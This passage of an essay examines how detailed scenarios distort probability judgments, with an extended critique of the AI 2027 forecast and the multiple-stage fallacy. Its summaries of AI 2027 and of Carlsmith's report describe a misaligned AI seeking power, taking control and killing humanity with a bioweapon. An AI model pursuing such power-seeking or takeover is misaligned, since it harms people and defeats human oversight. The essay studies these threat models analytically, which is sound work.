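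A single scenario tended to move judgments in its direction. When experts at the seaport changed their judgments about investments that suited their scenario, 63% of the changes were towards a more favourable view, compared with 47% of all changes. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgments, compared with 71% for the whole group. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the people most likely to be overconfident. However, anyone who starts at the top of the confidence scale cannot move higher, which also reduces the number of changes.

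In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between four strategies, ranging from committing money to specific projects to setting it aside for later decisions. After they saw several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. This is the most promising result for scenario planning, because a flexible plan can be useful even if nobody knows which future is most likely. But the workshop had no comparison group, and the questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, so some experts may have guessed which answers the organizers hoped for.

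### When every scenario seems likely

Several detailed scenarios can also make too many futures seem likely at once. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, but the experts gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Support theory predicts this kind of error when people judge several detailed possibilities separately.

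Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more. Foxes may see some truth in every story, including those a hedgehog can reject for contradicting a favourite theory.

Suppose an analyst thinks a small airline has an 80% chance of staying independent. She then reads three scenarios, one in which it goes bankrupt, one in which a rival buys it and one in which the government takes it over. She gives these outcomes 25%, 30% and 15%, and lowers the chance of independence to 70%. The four figures add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total to 100% and the chance of independence to 50%. She is now much less confident that the airline will stay independent, partly because all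 three scenarios described it losing its independence. If two of them had described how it stayed independent, her final figure might have been much higher.

The climate researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith went further in 2008 and argued against using detailed storylines to project energy use and carbon emissions. They thought added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes other ways to reach the same outcome harder to imagine. Even several storylines may therefore leave people with too narrow a range of possibilities. Emissions could be high because of cheap coal, rapid economic growth or a failed treaty, but someone who has read a vivid story about coal may forget the other causes. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to give probabilities for the quantities decision makers needed to know.

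A simple calculation supports their concern. If each of four storylines contains ten independent details, and each detail has a 50% chance of being right, each storyline has a probability of about 0.1%, so the four together have a probability of about 0.4%. Planners usually intend each storyline to represent a much broader group of futures, but a reader who divides 100% of the probability among the four storylines may not realize this.

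### A test with language models

Few of these studies measured whether thinking about several futures makes forecasts of real events more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured this in AI models. Four models from 2024 forecast the answers to 100 questions on subjects such as elections, conflicts and the economy. The study compared their forecasts under various instructions with their forecasts when simply asked for a probability.

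The researchers' "premortem" instructions asked a model to imagine that an event had happened and explain what led to it, then imagine that it had not happened and explain what prevented it. Other instructions asked the model to consider different scenarios in which the event did or did not occur. The premortem reduced the average squared error by only 0.008 and the scenario instructions by only 0.007, compared with a typical error of about 0.21. Neither improvement was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of instructions they had tested. In a second study with six models, combining the two made forecasts slightly worse, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

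The instructions did not make the models more cautious either. Their forecasts were on average about 15 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Newer models might respond differently, and so might people, who do not read instructions the same way. But the results do not support the idea that imagining both success and failure reliably improves a forecast.

### When several scenarios help

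An alternative scenario has to be believable to reduce overconfidence. Hirt and Markman showed this with 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season, when the Montreal Expos were one of seven teams competing for a division title. Some fans explained how the Expos might win, and some then explained how another team might win, such as the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to do well.

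| What the fans explained | Chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining how the Marlins might win had little effect. Likewise, when a writer adds a far-fetched scenario for balance, readers may remain almost as sure of the main one but think they have considered both sides.

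Even a good alternative scenario may only remove the confidence that the first one added. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, although they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher on average. If they had given the Phillies the same chance, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams. So their estimate for the Expos was probably too high even without an explanation.

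Adding more alternatives does not always help. In a 2002 study by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, people learned how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended. Those who had to think of ten other ways it could have ended showed more hindsight bias than those who had to think of two. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the real ending was hard to avoid. The study was about a past event, but a forecaster who struggles to write a tenth scenario could make the same mistake about the future. Two or three plausible alternatives are probably a better goal than ten.

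The scenarios should also differ in the assumptions that matter most. If three scenarios for a town all assume that its main employer stays, a planner learns nothing from them about what happens if it leaves. Scenarios also give readers little reason to question a long shared opening, such as the one before the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about advanced AI.

Readers who want probabilities should first list outcomes that do not overlap, including "something else", and give them estimates that add up to 100%. They can revise the estimates after reading the scenarios, but must take any increase for one outcome from the others so that the total stays at 100%. This also helps them avoid judging an outcome's probability by the number of scenarios about it, since a planner may have good reasons to write three scenarios about a rare disaster and only one about an ordinary year.

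Even without probabilities, scenarios can help planners find weaknesses in a plan. A port authority might discover that a new rail link would be worth building in all four of its scenarios, but a deeper harbour in only one. It could then build the rail link now and buy the land for the harbour, but wait to see how trade develops before digging.

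## Detailed AI scenarios and their readers

*AI 2027* is a useful test case because its authors meant it as a forecast and filled it with detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story has one long opening and two endings, and it describes how AI might develop from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at every mental task.

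In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2027 its systems can do almost all of the programming, and China steals the files that contain one of them. The AI then improves itself faster and faster. OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company continues without slowing down. By 2030 the AI has enough robots and factories to manage without people, and it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, which works.

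### Most likely and still improbable

The authors call the scenario their "best guess" but also "one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast that this future seemed the most likely to them but that the real one would probably differ in many ways.

When the team began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI had an even chance of reaching this level by 2027. By publication he had moved that date to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that the team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members expected slower progress, so Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of the futures they could imagine were slower.

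These descriptions sound as if they conflict, but one set of beliefs can fit them all. Here is an invented forecaster's view of when superintelligence will arrive:

| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 12% | 46% |
| 2030 | 10% | 56% |
| Later or never | 44% | |

The forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, and no other year is more likely. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 20%, and it does not pass 50% until 2030. Someone who hears only that 2027 is "the most likely year" could easily take it to mean "more likely than not".

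Besides the year, the story specifies its AI systems' goals. They come to pursue power, and other things that help with almost any goal, for their own sake. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the team had given this outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They chose it because they wanted to commit to something specific, and every other specific goal seemed unlikely too. If the year and the goals each have a 15% chance and don't affect each other, the chance of both is about 2%. Including the theft, the vote and the weapon would lower it further.

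The outcomes that readers worry about are more probable than the scenario's path to them, because AI with quite different goals could take control in some other year. But the chance of extinction is hard to work out from the story. In the race ending, a misaligned AI kills all humans. Lifland put the chance that one would do so at less than 50%, and thought that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the authors as predicting a "strong chance" that everyone would effectively be dead within six years. That may fairly summarize what some of them believed, but readers would need their probabilities as well as their story to know.

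### Whether the story runs too smoothly

A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will write a history in which nothing surprising happens. Lifland gave the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of occurring each month. Leaving it out is the better guess for any given month, but over the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027, the chance that no such event occurs is only 37%.

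The smooth path is still more likely than any other single path. A path whose only shock comes in a month the writer has picked has a probability of about 1%. A writer who adds a shock in March 2026 therefore makes the scenario much less likely to come true as written, but closer to what the future will probably be like. Lifland said the team had tried to avoid making the story too normal and probably should have included more surprises, though critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

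Inventions in the story also arrive on time. In January 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that never stops learning, and soon afterwards one that can reason without putting its thoughts into words. By September it has one that is better at AI research than any human. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that very few major advances go from idea to full use in six months. He in effect accuses the team of the planning fallacy, saying they ignore the field's long history of broken promises. People heard in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that AI would stop making things up within months.

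The authors wrote that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so a year's events might take anything from ten weeks to five years. But this range is in a note beside the story, and each event in the story has to have a date.

Marcus chose examples of failed predictions, but Alexander cites a successful scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo predicted American limits on chip exports to China, which came almost two years sooner than he expected. AI also learned to beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, while the flood of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. A good record is a fair reason to take a forecaster's details more seriously, but neither the failures nor the success can show how often dated predictions about AI come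 true. To find out, someone would have to collect such predictions before knowing the results and count how many came true early, on time, late or never.

### Style, graphs and appendices

Marcus argues that the scenario relies mostly on "narrative techniques" rather than forecasting. He says it reminds him of the Linda problem, since people love vivid scenarios but are bad at judging their probability. One technique he lists is a switch from technology to politics. Just when readers might ask how OpenBrain built its next AI, they learn instead that the President has seen it in a briefing. He also thinks the scenario describes the AI in neutral language at first and in more human terms later.

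Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that Alexander had rewritten the scenario several times to make it more engaging, but that the events in it were the team's best guess at what would happen. Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a great deal to the scenario's success, and that a story feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Alexander hoped the scenario would make the team's timeline of three to five years "feel plausible".

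Rewriting a forecast to make it more absorbing adds no evidence, so any extra confidence readers gain from the rewriting is a mistake. But a dull version of the same forecast would be no more likely to come true. An absorbing style is therefore a reason for readers to distrust their reaction to the story, and they have to judge the events on other grounds.

The comparison with the Linda problem is also a guess about readers. A reader would commit the conjunction fallacy only by judging the events of *AI 2027* more probable than superintelligence arriving by 2027 in any way. Nobody seems to have asked readers for both estimates. Readers may instead have raised both too far without breaking the conjunction rule.

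The scenario comes with graphs, footnotes and long appendices that forecast computing power, AI goals and the dates of important advances. Marcus says they make a thriller look like science. Lifland told AXRP that only part of the story was based on models built beforehand, though readers may suppose that all of it was. The team forecast computing power first and used those forecasts in the story. The models of when AI would take over programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. They changed little in the story because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken so much work.

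The appendices also support the story less firmly than their presence suggests. Marcus points out that only one of the three forecasts in one appendix put at least a 50% chance on superhuman programming by 2027, and that all three included some chance that it would come much later, possibly after 2050.

One of the models shows how much can depend on an assumption that few readers would notice. It used AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In one version, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 45 months in total (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, which equals 4.5 divided by 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years. The date is the same whether the time horizon starts at 15 minutes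 or a tiny fraction of a second.

The team did not rely on this curve alone, and progress could speed up. But a reader could not tell from the graph alone how much the early date depended on the choice of curve. Lifland told AXRP that the blogger titotal, who wrote a long critique of the timelines model, had made some good points and that the team had changed the model in response, but he thought the critique was too dismissive of the value of such forecasts. The team later also found an error in a graph it had shared. Most people cannot check a model in this way, so they may take the existence of an appendix as a sign that someone has checked it.

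### What a scenario can be used for

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think scenarios are useful even if they are unlikely to come true. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, they suggest testing a policy by trying to write a believable story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government or company is acting in its own interests. If no such story is possible, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

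The team found a flaw in its own plans while drafting a later scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI could outperform human programmers. The team realized that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this changed what they wanted governments to do first.

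The team also considers laws that make AI companies pay for harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must choose in autumn 2027 between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China. The team thinks the threat of a lawsuit would barely affect that choice. But it accepts that such laws could be valuable if the main danger is people misusing AI, because courts would still exist to enforce them. A policy that fails in one scenario can therefore still be worth having.

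Like the port authority's planning, this use of scenarios doesn't require them to be probable. But deciding how much to spend on preventing a danger requires some idea of how likely it is, which the scenario doesn't provide. The AI Futures Project recognizes that writing a detailed scenario may make people overestimate its likelihood, as in the experiments on imagining an event. It lists "illusory confidence" among the drawbacks of its method and says that perhaps the biggest risk is focusing too much on one scenario. It recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

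The team's inability to write a story can also mislead it, just as difficulty imagining a disease's symptoms misled people. Writers who cannot imagine how a policy would succeed may know too little about courts or diplomacy. Having others try to write the story would help, especially people who support the policy.

Another defence of the scenario is that it is one sample from a wide range of possible futures. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed the whole range. But readers saw only one sample, with a year in its title. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on 2027 more than he had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the team's median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining this. The note may do as little to weaken the story's influence as a fiction label did in Green and Brock's experiments. The team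 had also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

### Two endings with the same opening

The team wrote the race ending first. Lifland said they added the other to show what success might look like and which decisions would matter, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

The two endings diverge only after the committee's vote in late 2027. In both, AI takes over programming early that year, China steals OpenBrain's work, and the most advanced AI turns out to be misaligned. Comparing the endings shows a reader what might follow from these events, but doesn't help the reader judge whether the events will happen.

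Suppose a reader gives the opening a 10% chance and, if it happens, gives the race ending a 70% chance and the slowdown ending 30%. The race ending then has a 7% chance overall and the slowdown ending 3%. The other 90% covers futures the story leaves out. If those futures carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, they add 18 percentage points to the race ending's 7%, for a total risk of 25%. Most of the danger would then lie outside the story, and the reader would be wrong to quote either 7% or 70% as the chance of catastrophe.

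The endings may also have more in common than their authors intended. The team tried for some time to write a happy ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe, but could not find one that seemed realistic. Lifland agreed that people are luckier in the published slowdown ending than they should expect to be. Part of the difficulty may come from the opening, in which China is only a few months behind by late 2027 and the AI is already dangerous. A good ending might have been easier to write after a slower opening.

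Scenarios with different openings would test different assumptions. One might begin with AI taking over programming in 2027, another with an electricity shortage that holds back AI companies for a decade, and a third with governments limiting AI before it becomes dangerous. Readers could then compare the evidence for each opening, and planners could look for policies that help in all three. The AI Futures Project says it wants to write scenarios with different starting conditions for this reason.

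Such a set of scenarios could still lean towards fast progress. Lifland thinks that once AI can do all the programming at a leading company, there is an even chance that superintelligence will follow within two years, but about a 20% chance that it will take more than ten. He told AXRP that slow futures can be harder to analyse and feel less urgent, because people could deal with them later. These are sensible reasons to write fewer scenarios about slow futures, but they do not make those futures less likely.

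### How the predictions have turned out

One advantage of concrete predictions is that anyone can check them. The AI Futures Project began checking its own in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded more of the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
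| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was two months at most |
| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 | The team saw no sign of this by August |
| China's best AI is about six months behind | It was about four months behind on one index |

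If *AI 2027* is read as one long conjunction, it is already false, because a single wrong detail is enough to make it so and the table lists several. But almost any scenario this detailed would have failed by now, so the failure is only weak evidence against its forecast of rapid progress.

The team compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the story to judge the general direction. If a measure was supposed to rise by ten points and rose by six, progress was 60% as fast as predicted. In February the team estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. At that speed, an event 21 months into the story would take about 32 months, so events set at the start of 2027 would happen in late 2027. The leap to superintelligence would end in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team expected the leap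 to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August the estimate was between 70% and 90%, and the team used 75% as its working figure. This does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the new grading left out some old predictions, including those about tests in mid-2025, when AI had fallen well short. The figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, giving each prediction equal weight would have given a mean of 75% instead of 65%. The team preferred to average by category because almost half of the predictions were about computing power.

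Even a single prediction can look good or bad depending on the measure. The best score on the software test was 72% when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. By the team's count, the score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, a fifth as fast as predicted. But the outside review *Checking in on AI-2027* used an AI system's score of 82% from late September, three points short and a month late, and called the prediction "remarkably close". The review also gives an older system 80%, where the team counted 74.5%, perhaps because the two figures come from different ways of running the test.

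An estimate of how fast events are moving relative to a scenario can correct the scenario's timing only if the rest of the story is right. Such an estimate makes sense for revenue or test scores, which keep changing, but less sense for a single event such as China's merger of its AI research, which may be late or may never happen. The team called this part of the story "more of a miss", but judged the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. It also gave little weight to some correct predictions because they were too easy. For example, a passage on how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out.

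AI 2027 says that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 are much better grounded than the later ones, because they mostly extend existing trends. Someone who expects AI progress to stall in 2028 could have made many of the same predictions for 2025. Suppose the 2025 predictions had a 70% chance of doing as well as they did if superintelligence is coming within a few years, and a 60% chance if it is not. A reader who started with a 20% chance of early superintelligence should then raise it only to about 23%. The 2025 results are good evidence that the team understands current trends, but weak evidence about what a misaligned AI would do in 2030.

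The team's forecasts have shifted since publication, though less than headlines might suggest. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches the best human experts at almost every mental task had moved from 2028 to about 2030, though his most likely single year was still 2028 or 2029. In the August update, the team moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

### What is known about the effect on readers

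No published study appears to have measured how reading *AI 2027*, or any scenario of similar length, changes people's probability estimates. Lifland's impression is that many readers rightly came to take fast AI progress more seriously, but he could not observe how many of them came to take it too seriously.

The closest evidence comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people at a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They were asked before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe loss of control if nobody held back its development. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. People also became more confident in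 their answers, especially if their estimates had risen.

These results suggest that a single event can change newcomers' estimates a lot, but they don't show whether the new estimates were better. Only 89 people answered both surveys. They had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, such as one that heard a talk by a sceptic. A newcomer may also have good reason to change an estimate after hearing the arguments for the first time. The event included a two-sided conversation and questions, so its effect could be quite different from that of reading a story alone.

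In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four short passages, chosen at random. One was a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The others were an AI researcher's summary of the risks, an older warning mostly about other technologies and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Random assignment makes this a good way to compare the four passages, but it cannot isolate the effect of vividness, because the passages also differ in their authors, arguments and subjects.

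Researchers could isolate the effect of the story form by giving one group the story, a second group a plain list of the same events and reasons, and a third group nothing to read. All three would estimate the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 and of human extinction by 2030. If the list raised estimates as much as the story did, the reasons probably caused the increase. If the story raised them more, its style or order would be the likely cause of the difference. Asking for the estimates again a month later would show whether the story's effect lasted longer than the list's, as it did with product reviews.

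Marcus suspects that the scenario has also had an effect its authors did not want. He argues that stories of imminent superintelligence frighten American and Chinese hawks into racing faster and help AI companies raise money. This is possible, but it is itself a causal story, and he gives no measurements to support it.

### Stories of benefit and of slow progress

Hopeful stories about AI need the same checks. One might describe how AI takes over office work, displaced workers learn new trades and everyone becomes richer, as happened after earlier inventions. The AI Futures Project asks what would happen next if the AI could do the new jobs too, and how long it would take to build robots for manual work. A hopeful writer may have good answers, but would need more than the comparison with earlier inventions to support them.

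Stories of slow progress can be just as selective. Marcus thought AI agents like the scenario's first ones would probably remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years. Yet by September 2025 customers were paying for one programming agent, Claude Code, at a rate of more than $500 million a year. His doubt that AI would soon be great at research was better supported, since the AI Futures Project found in February 2026 that AI helped much less with other parts of AI research than with programming.

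The conjunction rule applies to detailed AI scenarios. A stall in AI for any reason is at least as likely as a stall because power stations cannot keep up, however convincing the more detailed story is.

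## Multiplying the steps of a scenario

A reader who suspects that a scenario is less likely than it seems can try to calculate its probability. The usual method is decomposition, which here means listing the steps the outcome needs, estimating the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those probabilities, as the chain rule requires.

Suppose a town hopes to have a railway station by 2035. A resident thinks there is a 60% chance that the government will approve the plan, a 70% chance that it will fund the plan if it approves it, and an 80% chance that the builders will then finish on time. Multiplying these gives about a 34% chance that the town will have its station by 2035. If he had only seen a brochure with drawings of the platform, he might have said 60% or 70%, because the drawings would not have made him think about funding or builders.

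But the same calculation can make a likely event look almost impossible. In 2016 Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many steps and multiplying badly judged probabilities. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who commit it often say they are avoiding the conjunction fallacy.

### When splitting a question helps

Experiments on decomposition have often used quantities that researchers can look up in an almanac. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested ten of them on 280 people. Some people guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated several parts that multiply to give it. The researchers measured the factor by which each estimate was wrong, so an estimate of twice or half the correct value has an error of 2.

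| Quantity | Correct answer | Average error, guessed directly | Average error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US each year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world each year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

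Estimating the parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions and reduced it for three of the four small ones, although several of these differences could have been due to chance. Most people find it hard to judge very large numbers, and the parts often let them work with smaller or more familiar ones. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people were as unsure about the parts as about the total, and their errors did not cancel out.

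Errors in the same direction compound. As MacGregor and Armstrong point out, if two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In a scenario with five steps, if each probability is 20% too low, the product is about a third of what it should be. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises using decomposition only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. It also recommends splitting the same question in several ways and combining the answers.

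These findings are only a rough guide to forecasting. Someone who has no idea how many car accidents happen in a year may still know roughly how many people live in the country. A forecaster rarely knows as much about a step in a scenario, such as whether a government would rescue a bank after a future crisis. The method seems more promising for rare events with good records, because people find very small probabilities as hard to judge as very large numbers.

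### Trump's six stages

The standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. In an article excerpted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he explained that he had assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of the contest's six stages, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving all of them.

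Trump had passed four of the stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. With two stages left, Silver's method would have given him 25%. To match the markets, Silver would have had to put the chances for those stages at something like 90% and 80%.

Trump's victory does not by itself show that 2% was too low, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that Silver may have been right to start with a low estimate, and that his clearer mistake was in the later stages. A candidate who had already survived four stages was probably much stronger than Silver had thought, so he should have had a better than even chance at each remaining stage. Using the markets' 74% for the last two stages combined raises the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. But 74% may be too high, because the markets'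 March figure reflected information that Silver could not have had in August.

Silver later thought 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable, according to a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that his early figures were "subjective odds", not the output of a statistical model. Silver thought there was too little history for a model, since the current nomination system dates only from 1972. Multiplying six guesses made the forecast look more precise than it was.

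### One cause behind several steps

Suppose a technology will develop either in a fast world or in a slow one, and the two are equally likely. A scenario needs five steps, each of which has a 90% chance in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those five probabilities gives about 3%. But the chance that all five happen is 59% in the fast world and almost zero in the slow one, so the true probability of the scenario is about 30%.

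The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each step:

| Step | Chance that the world is fast, before this step | Chance of this step, given the earlier ones | Chance of every step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 30% |

The 50% estimate was right for each step on its own, but it was too low for a step that followed earlier successes, because those successes make the fast world more likely. Early heads suggest a biased coin in the same way.

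Even people who know this may update too little. According to probability theory, supposing that something is true should change a person's other estimates as much as learning that it is true. But Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (*Updating*, 2012) found in three experiments that supposing had less effect than learning. If the forecaster moved only halfway from 50% to the correct figure at each step after the first, the product would be 11%, little more than a third of the right answer.

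A similar error can occur when a panel of experts judges the steps. Suppose one expert gives each of the five steps a probability of 90% and another gives each 10%. Their average for every step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 3% for the whole scenario. But multiplying each expert's own figures gives 59% and almost zero, which average 30%. Averaging the experts' final answers is therefore better than averaging their answers for each step.

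Steps can also make each other less likely. If a company can afford only one new factory, building it in Spain makes a second factory in Poland less likely, so multiplying the separate probabilities will overestimate the chance that the company builds both.

### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters who multiply the probabilities of steps often overlook other routes to the outcome. They may also avoid high probabilities, particularly if they have read a lot about overconfidence. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will never give a ten-step outcome more than 11%. A sceptic can therefore get a low probability by adding steps.

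Yudkowsky's worst example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people when they die in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman (2016) summarized the criticisms in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and replied that he had judged each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because any society able to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered reviving the frozen body, but gave this less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect it are toxic.

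Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. His first version had included so many kinds of "other" failure that together they had a 75% chance of preventing his revival, and he had since corrected this. But he denied looking for reasons to reject cryonics. He had wanted it to work, and before doing the calculation he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a problem that is harder to fix. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that happened, it would probably be because of something like cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, which would also make research into revival more likely. Kaufman would have had to reconsider about 30 probabilities in this way. He agreed that this is hard and that it is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

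He still thinks the method is useful, because it makes people consider every step and helps avoid the planning fallacy. He points out that businesses use it successfully to predict how many people will become customers. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 200 of them look at a coat, 40 put it in their basket and 20 pay. The shop can multiply 20%, 20% and 50% to find that 2% of visitors buy the coat. This works well because the shop counted what people did after they reached each stage, so its figures already reflect the earlier stages. Nobody has comparable figures for cryonics.

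A participant in the Good Judgment Project, which researched forecasting, recalled in a comment on Kaufman's discussion that the project's top forecasters used the method "all the time". This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that people can multiply stages without committing the fallacy.

### Eight steps at 5%

Marcus used this kind of calculation against *AI 2027*. He supposed that the scenario depended on eight unlikely developments, each with a 5% chance, and treated them as independent "for simplicity". Multiplying the eight chances gives about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that the chance of the scenario's darker ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero", and that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

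If each development has a 5% chance, the conjunction rule limits the whole scenario to at most 5%, whether or not the developments are independent. The rest of the reduction comes from assuming independence. The result is very different if there is a 5% chance of very fast progress, which would give each development a 90% chance, and each otherwise has a 0.5% chance. Each development still has about a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is about 2%, more than 500 million times Marcus's figure. These numbers are invented too, but some dependence is likely, since AI that was great at research would make the later inventions easier.

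Marcus's calculation therefore supports the claim that *AI 2027* will not come true exactly as written, which its authors also expected. It gives almost no information about the overall chance that people will lose control of AI, because Marcus does not estimate the probability of the other ways this could happen.

Marcus's own argument also suggests that the scenario's ending could still happen after a missed date. He writes that if any of the developments is late, the whole timeline moves back, but his multiplication treats a late development as one that never happens. If each of the eight had a 5% chance of arriving on schedule but an 80% chance of arriving eventually, the chance of all eight eventually arriving would be 17%, even if they were independent. Marcus doubts that human-level AI will arrive within three years, but says he cannot promise that it won't within ten.

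### Two longer calculations about AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more careful calculation in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power its makers did not intend it to have. He judged how likely each premise was, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
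|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of it seeks power and does enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| It takes power from nearly all of humanity, permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

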